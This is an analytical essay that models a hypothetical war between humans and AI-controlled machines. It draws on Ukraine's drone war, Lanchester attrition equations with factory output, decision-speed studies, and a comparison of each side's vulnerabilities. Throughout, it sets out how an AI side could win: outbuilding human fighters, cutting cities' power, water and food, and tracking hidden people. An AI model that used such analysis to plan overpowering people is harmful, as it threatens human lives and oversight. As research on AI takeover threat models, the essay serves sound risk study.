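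The largest reported robot assault is much less certain. Russian military channels claimed that 28 Ukrainian robots attacked near the town of Lyman in late October and that Russian drones stopped the attack. They said 18 of the robots carried anti-tank launchers, two carried automatic grenade launchers and eight carried explosives. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the attack by 6 November, according to Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026). Focus' *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026) also treats it as unconfirmed. Channel 24 presents the attack as fact and calls it unprecedented, but it relies on the same Russian reports.

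Even in an attack without infantry, people do most of the work. Operators steer the robots using low-mounted cameras that show little of the ground ahead, while a reconnaissance crew watches from above. Others plan the route, prepare the explosives and protect the radio link. Channel 24 says that robots dropped behind Russian lines then move to their targets autonomously, which would be a real step towards automated attack. However, these reports describe robots only destroying positions and don't describe them occupying those positions afterwards.

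### Why the front moves so slowly

Cheap drones have made it extremely dangerous to gather troops near the front. ISW describes a "kill zone" where drones threaten anyone who moves, which reached 15 to 25 kilometres from the front line in May 2026. Neither army has been able to gather enough soldiers or heavy vehicles within 30 kilometres of the front for a major breakthrough.

Russian infantry therefore advance in tiny groups. ISW describes teams of one to three soldiers who slip past Ukrainian positions and meet behind them. Vivdych's *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes* (2026) says a Ukrainian brigade was still reporting groups of two to four in late November. Russia used these tactics and attacks on Ukrainian supply routes to capture the city of Pokrovsk, which took 22 months. Bad weather sometimes helps. In November 2025, dense fog hid a column of Russian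 vehicles on its way to attack Pokrovsk. Ukrainian drones would normally have destroyed it.

Russia's gains have since almost stopped. Its forces took an average of 9.76 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2025 and 2.9 in the same months of 2026. In September and October they lost more ground than they took, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026). In November they made a net gain of 19.89 square kilometres, and Ukraine's General Staff claimed to have killed or seriously wounded 68,104 Russian soldiers, the highest monthly figure of the war (Fakty ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026)). AFP calculated from ISW data that Russia had gained about 10.5 square kilometres a month since May, compared with hundreds a month in 2024 and 2025 (Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine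 restricted in November*).

A side that wins control of the air with drones can still move its forces. In March 2026, Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions. During Operation Vivaldi in September, armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications near Lyman without coming under drone attack. Zoria's *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War saw this as a sign of Ukraine's superiority in drones.

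ISW attributes Ukraine's progress earlier in the year to better planning, attacks on Russian air defences and supply lines, and brief local control of the air, with some help from Russia's loss of Starlink. It expected the advantage to last only until Russia adapted. The commander of Vivaldi said his forces had recovered 277 square kilometres, and Zelensky claimed another 875 near Oleksandrivka since January, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026). Together, these gains would be about 1% of the territory Russia occupies.

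The slow front suggests that people trying to retake control would mostly be at a disadvantage, because they would have to attack, and a crowd of lightly armed volunteers would be an easier target than the Russian army. Their best chance of advancing would be to blind or jam the drones in one area first, or to move in small groups and in bad weather. Where people already held a town or province, cheap drones would help them defend it, as they help defenders in Ukraine.

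The machine side would also have trouble taking ground. Molloy repeats an old army saying that aircraft "cannot hold ground", and one of her interviewees stressed that soldiers can endure for months in conditions that machines cannot. Drones can stop an enemy from using a field, but an occupying force also has to search cellars and guard crossroads. Until ground robots could do that reliably, the machine side would need human collaborators to occupy hostile territory.

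### Strikes on factories and fuel

Drones have made it much easier to attack industry far behind the front. According to Molloy, Ukraine launched 110 long-range drones in January 2024 and 7,000 in March 2026. More than 100 air defence systems surround Moscow, but in June 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a refinery there that supplies about 40% of the city's fuel. Ukrainian officials and analysts estimate that such attacks have stopped about a third of Russia's oil refining.

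Even very good defences let some attackers through. If Ukraine stopped 94% of the drones in the May attack, as it claims, 94 still got past. A refinery or power station can't be hidden, so an attacker can keep sending drones until enough get through to do serious damage. This supports the argument that the machine side's large fixed sites would be a weakness, as long as people could still make or buy thousands of long-range drones.

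The attacks have damaged Russia but have not come close to defeating it. Reuters estimated that they cut Russia's oil production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April, yet its oil revenue rose from a year earlier because war in Iran had pushed up prices. Russia also moved supply depots that had been 60 to 80 kilometres behind the front back to 100 kilometres or more. That made it harder to supply its troops, but they kept fighting.

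### Human armies behind the machines

Molloy notes that drones reduce the danger to supply troops but require far more technical support. Crews need charged batteries, spare parts, explosives and communications equipment every day, and a unit that stops receiving them can lose its view of the battlefield within hours. People do nearly all of this work on both sides. The war therefore gives no direct evidence of how long an automated force could fight if robots had to command, supply and repair it.

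Both armies also have a country supplying them. Ukraine has factories, foreign money and allies who supply weapons, and it can train pilots far from the front. People rising against AI that already ran the police and the factories might have none of these. They would probably have to start with captured drones and small workshops, and the AI could use its cameras to search for those workshops.

Human and machine forces may differ most in how they replace their losses. ISW reports that Russia's casualties have exceeded its recruitment since December 2025. According to a Ukrainian government initiative, Russia recruited about 940 soldiers a day in early 2026, when it needed at least 1,100 to meet its yearly target. By Ukraine's count, Russia was losing nearly 2,300 a day in November. A machine force would not face this shortage as long as its factories could replace its losses.

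## Attrition when one side can replace its losses

Two simple equations give a rough idea of how much steady replacement helps a force. Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, published them in *Aircraft in Warfare* (1916) to describe two forces that shoot at each other until one is gone.

Let H be the number of people fighting and M the number of machines. Each machine disables a people per day, and each person disables b machines per day. The two forces then shrink at these rates:

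dH/dt = −aM

dM/dt = −bH

Here dH/dt is the change in H per day. Suppose 2,000 people fight 1,000 machines, and a and b are both 0.01. On the first day, the machines disable 10 people and the people disable 20 machines. On the second day, fewer machines are shooting at the people, so the people's losses fall slightly, and their numerical lead grows each day.

### The square law

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dH/dM = aM/bH, or bH dH = aM dM. Adding up both sides over the whole battle shows that bH² − aM² never changes. If it is positive at the start, it stays positive, so people can't be the side that runs out. They win if

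bH² > aM².

Under Lanchester's square law, a force's strength is the effectiveness of each fighter times the square of the number of fighters, so a force with half as many fighters needs each one to be four times as effective to be equal. Counting a "machine" as one drone or as a squad of ten doesn't change the result, because regrouping the units changes both sides of the comparison by the same factor (MacKay, *Lanchester combat models*, 2005).

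The law assumes that everyone can fight at once. In MacKay's example, a red army has twice as many soldiers as a green army, but each green soldier is three times as effective. Red wins if the armies meet in a single battle, but green wins with nearly 60% of its soldiers left if it can fight the two halves of the red army one after the other. The human side's numbers would help it much less if the machines could fight one city at a time.

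MacKay also describes how a small, very effective force could avoid the square law at first. If a few advanced weapons face a huge crowd, each weapon finds targets easily, but most of the crowd can't get close enough to shoot back. Extra people then add targets without adding much firepower. This could easily happen to lightly armed volunteers facing drones.

### Dispersed fighters and guerrillas

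Lanchester's linear law applies when both sides fire into an area without seeing individual targets, as artillery often does. Each side's losses then depend on both the number of enemies firing and the number of its own fighters in the area. The loss rates become −aHM and −bHM, with much smaller values of a and b. People win if bH > aM, so doubling their numbers only doubles their strength.

In guerrilla war, one side can see its targets and the other often can't. Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, showed that guerrillas who attack with the right tactics can defeat regular troops with more soldiers and better weapons. If hidden people ambush machines that can only fire into the area around them, the equations become

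dH/dt = −aHM

dM/dt = −bH,

and the same method as before gives victory to the people if bH > aM²/2. Suppose the machines outnumber the guerrillas two to one. The guerrillas still win if each machine begins by disabling fewer than half as many people per day as each guerrilla disables machines. In an open battle under the square law, it would have to be fewer than a quarter.

Deitchman adds that the regulars can win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, but that this is extremely hard unless they greatly outnumber the guerrillas. AI that ran the cameras and drones might find it easier. Once it could see the people it was shooting at, hiding would no longer protect them, and they would still be too scattered to help one another.

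### Adding a factory

None of these equations allows for new machines. If the machine side's factories deliver p machines a day, its equation becomes

dM/dt = p − bH.

The effect is easiest to see by following the people's lead, L = √b·H − √a·M, which is positive when they are ahead under the square law. Putting the two equations together gives

dL/dt = √(ab)·L − √a·p.

The first term makes a lead grow in proportion to its own size, because the side that is ahead suffers fewer losses each day. The second term is what the factories take away. People win if their lead grows faster than the factories reduce it, which requires a starting force of

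H > √(a/b)·M + p/b.

The first part is the number of people needed if the AI had no factories. The second part, p/b, is the number needed just to destroy each day's new machines.

In an invented example, 2 million people fight 1 million machines, and a and b are both 0.01. Without factories, people win in about 55 days with 1.73 million left. If factories make 10,000 machines a day, or 1% of the machines' initial force, p/b is 1 million. People then need 2 million at the start, which is exactly what they have, so the factories' output cancels their two-to-one advantage.

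| Machines built per day | People needed at the start | Result with 2 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | People win with 1.73 million left |
| 5,000 | 1.5 million | People win with 1.62 million left |
| 10,000 | 2 million | Machines dwindle but never quite run out; people fall towards 1 million |
| 12,000 | 2.2 million | Machines win with 1.34 million left |

If the factories made 12,000 machines a day, then for more than three months a commander who counted only the forces in the field would think people were winning, and would learn of the defeat far too late. After 110 days there would be 600,000 machines and 1.2 million people, the same two-to-one ratio as at the start. But that many people could destroy only 12,000 machines a day, as many as the factories made. From then on the number of machines would rise, and about 140 days later there would be no people left in the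 fight.

People can replace their losses too. In this example, each recruit offsets one new machine, so Russia's intake of about 940 soldiers a day in early 2026 would offset less than a tenth of an output of 10,000 machines a day.

Factory output matters even more under the linear law. If both sides are equally effective, people lose one fighter for each machine they destroy, so factory output shrinks their lead of 1 million by 10,000 a day and eliminates it after 100 days. A bigger army would only postpone this, because people firing blindly into an area can never destroy the last machine before another arrives.

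Ten thousand machines a day is far more than the roughly 140 humanoid robots a day that makers shipped in the first nine months of 2026, by Counterpoint's count, but less than the 27,000 or so drones a day that Ukraine claims to make. Many of those drones destroy themselves when they hit a target, whereas in the equations a machine keeps fighting until someone disables it. The estimate from Ukraine's war is roughly seven drones per casualty. At that rate, 10,000 single-use drones a day would disable about 1,400 people a day, and a stockpile of a million would disable about 140,000 before it ran out. After that, the machine side could use drones only as fast as its factories made them.

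### When output keeps growing

So far the factories have made the same number of machines every day. If their output starts at p and grows at a rate g, the equation for the lead gives this requirement:

H > √(a/b)·(M + p/(√(ab) − g)).

As g approaches √(ab), the number of people needed grows without limit, because a lead in the fighting grows at a rate of at most √(ab). If output grows at least that fast, it will eventually overtake any lead, and no starting number of people is enough unless they take or destroy the factories.

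In the example √(ab) is 1% a day, which would mean output doubling every 69 days. Binder's automated economy would take a year or two to double, but that doesn't give people a large margin, because the formula overstates their chances when output is growing. The equations allow the number of machines to fall below zero, as if people could destroy machines before anyone had built them. In a real war they would have to wait for each new machine to appear.

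Once that error is corrected, a human force of fixed size that never reaches the factories eventually loses if machine production keeps growing, however slowly. Suppose people have cleared the field and have 1.6 million fighters left, who can destroy 16,000 machines a day. If the factories make 5,000 a day, people can destroy every new machine at first. But if output doubles every year, it will pass 16,000 a day after about 20 months, and machines will begin to accumulate again. If it doubles every two years, that will take about 40 months.

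A large enough human force could therefore clear the field of robots for a while, however fast robot production grew. The faster production grew, the less time the humans would then have to capture the factories or shut them down. More recruits would give them more time, but the time limit would disappear only if the number of recruits grew as fast as production.

### Attacking the factories

The number of people needed falls quickly once they can damage production. If their attacks cut output by 1% a day, output halves every 69 days and g is −0.01. In the example, the number needed drops from 2 million to 1.5 million, so nearly half a million people could leave the main battle to attack factories and their side would still win.

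If people could shut down every factory after 30 days, they would need only about 1.26 million at the start, compared with about 1.63 million if it took 100 days. Permanently removing a third of the output, the share of Russian oil refining that Ukrainian drones have reportedly stopped, would cut the number needed to about 1.67 million.

Capturing a factory could be worth twice as much as destroying it. If a factory that made 1,000 machines a day began making equally good ones for the human side, the machine side would get 1,000 fewer a day and the human side would get 1,000 more. This would work only if people could run the factory and trust the software in the machines it made.

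These calculations leave out the fighters lost in reaching the factories. The machine side would defend its factories heavily, and the attackers might lose far more than one fighter for each machine they destroyed. The machine side could also repair the damage, so attacks would reduce production only if they did damage faster than it could be repaired. If attacks removed 1% of output a day and repairs restored 1%, production would stay the same, and the half-million people sent to attack the factories would be missing from the main battle.

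### How well the equations fit real battles

The best-known battle to fit the square law is Iwo Jima, where American forces captured a Japanese-held island in 1945. *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) tested the law on this battle with an equation that included daily American troop arrivals. About 54,000 landed at first, and another 19,000 followed within days. The 21,500 Japanese received no reinforcements.

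Engel judged by eye that the fit was good. In *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima Data*, Stymfal (2022) measured it with R², which is 1 when a model reproduces the data exactly and 0 when it does no better than predicting the average. Engel's model scored 0.99. Each Japanese soldier put about five times as many opponents out of action per day as each American did, but the Americans had enough troops to overcome this. By Engel's values, the first 54,000 Americans ashore could have won without reinforcements, though only about 23,000 of them would have been left.

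In *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"*, Samz (1972) found that corrected data also fitted the law closely. But the test is easier to pass than it looks, because nobody has daily figures for the Japanese and Engel had to calculate their numbers from the law he was testing. Stymfal also found that the linear law scored 0.90, and that a "logarithmic" law, in which an army's losses depend only on its own size, scored 0.94. When he calculated day by day how many Americans each Japanese soldier disabled, the number varied widely and tended to fall, although Lanchester's equations treat it as constant.

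The laws do much worse on battles with daily records from both sides. The most studied are the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45 and the battle of Kursk between German and Soviet forces in 1943. *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign* (Bracken, 1995) found that the linear law fitted. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air missions, and found that neither the linear nor the square law fitted. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) explained the disagreement by showing that many versions of the equations fit these battles about equally well, and that none of the basic laws fits them particularly well.

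Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010) collected the scores in *Putting the art before the force*. Lucas and Turkes found an R² of around 0.1 for all three laws at Kursk. Another study counted only the troops fighting each day and got 0.62 for the linear law, 0.54 for the logarithmic law and 0.29 for the square law. Dividing the battle into four phases raised all three to about 0.8. But using just the average losses in each phase also gave 0.8, so including the number of soldiers on each side barely improved the fit.

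Pincombe and colleagues also found that, in the Kursk data, an army's losses rose with its own numbers and had no visible connection with the size of the enemy's force. For most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in action, whereas Lanchester's equations assume that more soldiers means more shooting.

*Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models* (Hartley and Helmbold, 1995) also found that data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War did not fit a square law with constant effectiveness. The Dupuy Institute, which studies historical battles, wrote in *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) that the Ardennes and Kursk tests had failed.

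MacKay expects the equations to fit poorly because they describe constant slaughter without tactics, and people in the middle of that seldom keep good records. The good records that exist are more likely to describe a series of small, separate fights. Newer versions can fit better. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reports errors below 0.5% for German losses at Kursk, compared with 7% for the standard law early in the battle. But fitting a flexible model to a battle that ended 80 years ago is much easier than predicting a future one.

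The threshold of 10,000 machines a day applies only to this example, because a and b would change whenever one side introduced a new jammer or interceptor, as both armies in Ukraine have done repeatedly. If a better weapon doubled b, people would need to start with only about 1.2 million instead of 2 million.

### Models of drone swarms

Recent models replace Lanchester's two totals with individual drones that move and shoot. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), a red swarm flies towards a valuable target and a blue swarm comes out to meet it. The model treats weapon range and rate of fire separately, whereas Lanchester combined them in one number. Planners can therefore compare the benefit of extra drones with that of better weapons.

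*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) shows how much the estimated number of drones needed for defense can depend on a detail of the calculation. In its scenario, drones defend a target against 50 attackers with longer-range weapons, partly by making the attackers steer around them. In a simple version of the model, defenders keep diverting attackers even after being shot down, and far fewer than 50 defenders seem to be enough. Two versions that correct this mistake require about 52 and 65.

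Both are simulations, with no real battle to check them against, and both start with swarms of a fixed size. They are more useful for planning a single engagement than for judging a war in which new drones arrive every day.

Factories matter even if none of these models is accurate, because new machines add to the opening force however the losses occur. In a three-week war, the example's factories would add about 210,000 machines to an opening force of a million, so the opening count would matter most. After 100 days they would have built another million, and people who still couldn't reach the factories would have to destroy those too.

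## Whether faster decisions win battles

A force that makes decisions faster than its enemy could gain an advantage within minutes, even if its plans were no better, whereas factories take weeks or months to replace losses.

### Boyd's decision cycle

The usual argument for speed comes from John Boyd, a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force. He divided the decision cycle, which soldiers call the OODA loop, into four steps: observe, orient (work out what the observations mean), decide and act. A drone crew might see lorries on a road, conclude that they are carrying shells to a nearby battery, choose to attack the first one and launch a drone. If the lorries have turned off by the time the drone arrives, the crew has to start again.

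*Non-Book Review*, an essay on John Boyd's ideas, illustrates them with the jet fighters of the Korean War. The Soviet MiG-15 could out-climb and out-turn the American F-86, but Boyd thought dogfights depended more on predicting the enemy's next move before he could predict yours. Much American doctrine now builds on this idea. According to *Colonel John Boyds Thoughts on Disruption*, a side that keeps acting before its opponent can finish observing and deciding forces the opponent to start again each time, and so takes the initiative.

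INFORMS (2010), a society for operations researchers, calls the common summary of Boyd's theory, "the shorter OODA loop always wins", an over-simplification. Boyd left mostly lecture slides, so his followers still argue about what he meant. The passages quoted in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015) treat relative tempo, changes of rhythm and the ability to learn as more important than absolute speed. A commander who has misread the enemy gains nothing by acting on the mistake sooner, and the AI in the scenario would misread the enemy about as often as a good human staff does.

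### Hyperwar and swarms

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he describes a possible "singularity" on the battlefield, when combat becomes too fast for people to follow. Chen Hanghui of the Chinese army's command college wrote that people would then have to give most decisions to machines. The retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain call a similar idea "hyperwar".

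Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, think human commanders would become bottlenecks in such a war. They quote Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." They also expect AI to become far more intelligent than any person, but human commanders would be bottlenecks even if AI were only faster.

Scharre thinks the biggest change would be in coordination. A squad usually has about 7 to 14 soldiers, and each larger unit combines three to five smaller ones, because a commander can't direct a hundred subordinates at once. With ten soldiers to a squad and four units under each commander, a division of about 10,000 needs five levels of command above the squad. If each level took 20 minutes to prepare orders for the units below it, the squads would receive their orders after 100 minutes. An AI system could instruct every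 robot directly, as long as its communications worked.

The robots could also fight as a swarm, which Scharre defines as a group whose members move separately but respond to what the others do. A swarm could scatter under fire, regroup and attack from several directions at once. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre said that the drones in Ukraine mostly did not cooperate like this. He expects small swarms fairly soon, but thinks that swarming across a whole battlefield is probably decades away, if it comes at all.

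### AI against fighter pilots

In 2020, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, held the AlphaDogfight Trials. AI programs flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other, and the winner, from the company Heron Systems, then faced an experienced Air Force pilot who wore a virtual-reality headset. *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) reports that the program beat him 5–0.

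The rules of DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials favoured the programs. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, and accepted new commands 50 times a second. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Each fight was one against one and lasted at most five minutes. Pope and colleagues' program came second in the trials and beat a graduate of the Air Force's weapons school 5–0.

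Later tests used real aircraft. Starting in 2023, the X-62A, a modified F-16, flew mock dogfights under AI control against a crewed F-16, but American officials have not said which side won. In April 2026, the X-62A completed 27 intercepts of a crewed T-38 in eight flights, according to El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI*. This time the AI had to find the other aircraft with an infrared sensor, but the T-38 served as a target, so the test did not measure how well the AI would do against a pilot trying to win.

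In July, AI flew a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a test pilot in the cockpit who could take over by flipping a switch (Smith 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). On 26 October, two uncrewed FQ-44A jets flew coordinated combat manoeuvres for the first time (Καραϊωσηφίδης 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*). Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* calls AI dogfights within visual range routine. The next step is combat at longer range, where reaction time matters less and the pilot has to judge incomplete information from sensors.

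### AI against drone racers

Drone racing is a better test of real-world control, because the AI has to steer by its own sensors. In 2022, the University of Zurich's Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots. It won several heats on an indoor track and set the fastest time, but its developers had trained part of the system with motion-capture cameras that tracked the drone from outside.

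An April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi banned such help. Each AI drone had one forward-facing camera and a motion sensor, and had to fly two laps through 11 gates. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. None of its human opponents finished their heats against it, and the AI drone didn't finish the final either.

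The drone worked out its position using a map of the gates and their size and shape. Flying faster also made it less reliable. The version that won a separate time trial crashed in two of its seven flights, while a slower version completed 88% of 43 flights. In a race between four AI drones, Bahnam and colleagues' drone flew into another because it had no way to detect other aircraft.

In the next contest, in January 2026, the human champion MinChan Kim beat the drone of another team, TII Racing, by five races to four, according to Business Wire's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). The drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover. Kim often let it take an early lead, flew carefully and waited for it to crash, Khaleej Times reports. A TII researcher said that a human pilot could recover from a collision but her team's drone couldn't,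 and that unfamiliar light or turbulence from a nearby drone could also make it lose control. In a race between four AI drones the same day, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course and only one finished cleanly.

The results show that AI can fly faster than the best pilots on a course it knows. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform in a fight over a smoky city, where the defenders could move the obstacles.

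### AI against planning staffs

In 2025, the US Air Force ran a series of planning tests called DASH. The second asked AI tools and human staff to plan attacks, given a set of targets, aircraft and weapons. The humans produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI produced ten in about eight seconds, roughly 400 times the rate, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. The official account, Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, reports that the software was as accurate as the humans. The developers had only two weeks to build the software.

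The AI did better in the third test, which included harder problems such as protecting a drifting warship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of their plans were viable. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

That comparison favours the AI. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems and put the human planners under stress. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, but the company behind the best tool had first converted all of it into a form its software could use. Producing possible plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out. Host's *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (2026)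 reports that a follow-up test in 2026 again found faster decisions.

Still, an army under surprise attack would also face unfamiliar problems under stress, so the planning tests are good evidence that AI could give the machine side workable plans sooner, at least where it had clean data.

### How much time fast decisions can save

However quickly an AI decides, its drones still have to reach their targets. Suppose it takes 0.5 minutes to detect a target, 10 to decide what to do and 5 to fly there. The whole cycle takes 15.5 minutes. If decisions become instant, it takes 5.5, so the force can strike

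15.5 ÷ 5.5 ≈ 2.8 times as fast.

No further improvement in thinking speed can raise that number. Decisions ten times as fast already make the cycle 2.4 times as fast, so even a modest AI system would get most of the gain. In general, if deciding takes a share f of the cycle, faster decisions can make the cycle at most 1/(1 − f) times as fast, a limit known in computer science as Amdahl's law.

The share varies greatly between tasks, as these invented examples show:

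| Task | Time to decide | Time for everything else | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike by drones already nearby | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 5 times |
| Strike from a launch site | 10 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 2.8 times |
| Strike on a target that takes 3 hours to find | 10 minutes | 185 minutes | 1.05 times |
| Moving an army | 3 days | 27 days | 1.11 times |

A 2.8-fold gain could matter a great deal. A lorry that stops for ten minutes to unload would escape the slower force but not the faster one. If each machine disabled 2.8 times as many people a day as a result, then under Lanchester's square law people would need about 1.67 million fighters instead of 1 million to beat a million machines. This assumes the machines have enough ammunition for the extra strikes and people keep exposing themselves at the same rate.

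Faster decisions speed up a moving army only slightly, but the gain can add up. An army that takes 27 days per move instead of 30 can make 11 moves in the time its enemy makes ten. A fast planner could also compare thousands of routes and find one with fewer traffic jams, which would shorten the movement itself. If that cut the 27 days to 24, the army would be 25% faster than it was at 30 days. Over a long campaign, this might let it reach several important towns first, though it would still need fuel and lorries to get there.

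### Why some scholars doubt that speed decides wars

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces, which he calls force employment, explains victory better than its numbers or technology. Since the First World War, successful armies have survived heavy firepower by spreading out, using cover, keeping reserves behind the front, and having some units fire to keep the enemy's heads down while others move. A force that hides well takes longer to find, so faster decisions give its enemy a smaller speed-up, only 5% for the target that takes three hours to find.

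Biddle also stresses that these methods are difficult and many armies fail to master them. A professional army on the human side might master them, but untrained volunteers probably would not. Human-level AI could learn the same methods, and cameras throughout a city would make hiding much harder. Scharre partly agrees with Biddle, since he thinks finding the best way to use a new weapon matters more than having it first.

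Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay make a different objection in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a way to make predictions easily, and argue that decisions also need good data and judgment about which outcomes matter. Both are often lacking in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to make people more important. Their point about judgment is much weaker here, because AI that judges only as well as people would still do it faster. Their point about data still holds, because people could deceive the AI with false radio traffic and dummy vehicles, and it would then quickly attack the wrong places.

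Speed can also multiply mistakes. If an AI made a hundred times as many decisions an hour as a human staff and got them wrong a tenth as often, it would still make ten times as many mistakes an hour. Scharre gives the example of American Patriot air-defence systems, which hit friendly aircraft in 2003. He also fears a "flash war", which would resemble the sudden stock-market crashes that trading programs have caused, except that nobody could halt it the way exchanges can suspend trading.

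Copies of one AI system might also all make the same mistake, so a decoy that fooled one could fool the rest. But the machine side could correct every copy within minutes of noticing the mistake, so people would have to use a new trick on a large scale the first time.

### Where speed would matter most

Speed would matter most in air defence. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 67 seconds, and a crew that spends 30 seconds discussing it has lost nearly half its time to shoot. Warships have had automatic modes for this problem since at least the 1980s, according to Scharre. The human side could use such systems too, if it still controlled them and trusted their software.

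The machine side would have a clearer advantage in cyber operations, where an attack requires no physical transport and can cross the world in a fraction of a second. Scharre expects AI to change this kind of fighting soonest. He points out that people had to design each new version of the Conficker worm by hand as it spread across the internet. Human-level AI could rewrite an attack as soon as defenders blocked it. Disconnecting a computer would remove that advantage, but it would also stop any work the computer did over the network.

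AI would also have the advantage in duels between drones, because a few tenths of a second can determine whether an interceptor hits. The racing results suggest that the AI would fly faster but might crash more often, though crashes matter less when the drones are cheap.

Faster decisions would not help much in a siege. Unless the besieger finds a way in, a city with food for 90 days can hold out for about 90 days, whether the besieger plans in a second or a week. Supply columns can move no faster than their lorries, and an occupying force needs a guard at each crossroads all day. Fast strikes could even slow an advance, as drone strikes have in Ukraine. Humans would do best to avoid fights that depend on reaction time and make the AI side search for hidden forces, haul supplies and guard large areas.

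## What each side can be hurt by

Hiding from the machines would help people only if they could last longer without supplies than the machine side could. The two sides need different things, so a shortage that cripples one may hardly affect the other. A long power cut would stop a data centre, but a farmer with a rifle could still fight. Drones could keep flying after a failed harvest that starved a city.

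| Need | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Food, which keeps for months | Electricity, constantly or from batteries |
| Supplies | Water, medicine, fuel, ammunition | Chips, motors, batteries, ammunition |
| Repair | Small wounds heal; serious ones need a doctor | Most faults need a spare part and a robot or person to fit it |
| Communication | Useful, but small groups can fight without it | Needed to steer many machines and share what copies learn |
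| Replacement time | Months to train an adult, about 20 years to raise one | Minutes to copy software, years to build a large data centre |
| Shelter | Almost any warm, dry building | A shed for drones; a fixed building with cooling for a data centre |
| Morale | Fear can end resistance, and anger can prolong it | Possibly no fear of loss, but copies might stop cooperating |

Some of these shortages would hurt within days and others only after years.

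### Food, water and disease

People can survive for weeks without food but only a few days without water. City dwellers depend on electric pumps for water and lorries for food, so AI that controlled the power grid and the roads could cut off both. People who need insulin or dialysis would be in danger first.

Crowded armies and refugees also fall ill. In the American Civil War, disease killed about twice as many soldiers as combat did. Clean water, vaccines and antibiotics have since made such losses much rarer, but the machine side might control the industry that supplies them. An outbreak, natural or deliberate, would directly harm only the human side.

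People might also lose time working out who was attacking them. RAND, an American research organisation, designed a crisis game in which players advise the President after a cyberattack. They learn only in the second turn, about a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. A game can't show whether such an attack would work, but a week's delay would be too long if a real attack cut off a city's water.

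Outside the cities, people would be much harder to defeat this way. A fighter cut off from everyone else can still find water, walk home and join another group a month later, while a drone with an empty battery stays where it landed until somebody fetches it. Villages with wells and fields could hold out for years, though farming without fuel or factory-made fertiliser could not feed all 8 billion people.

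### RAND's study of extinction

In the RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon examined whether AI could kill everyone. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and scattered. They tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

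*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer's article in Scientific American, summarises the results. The world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads could not hit everyone or make all farmland radioactive, so some people would probably survive even if AI launched them all. The researchers could not rule out extinction through disease, but an illness that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and some communities would isolate themselves before it arrived. Gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide could make the planet uninhabitable, but the AI would have to get them produced on an enormous scale without anyone stopping it.

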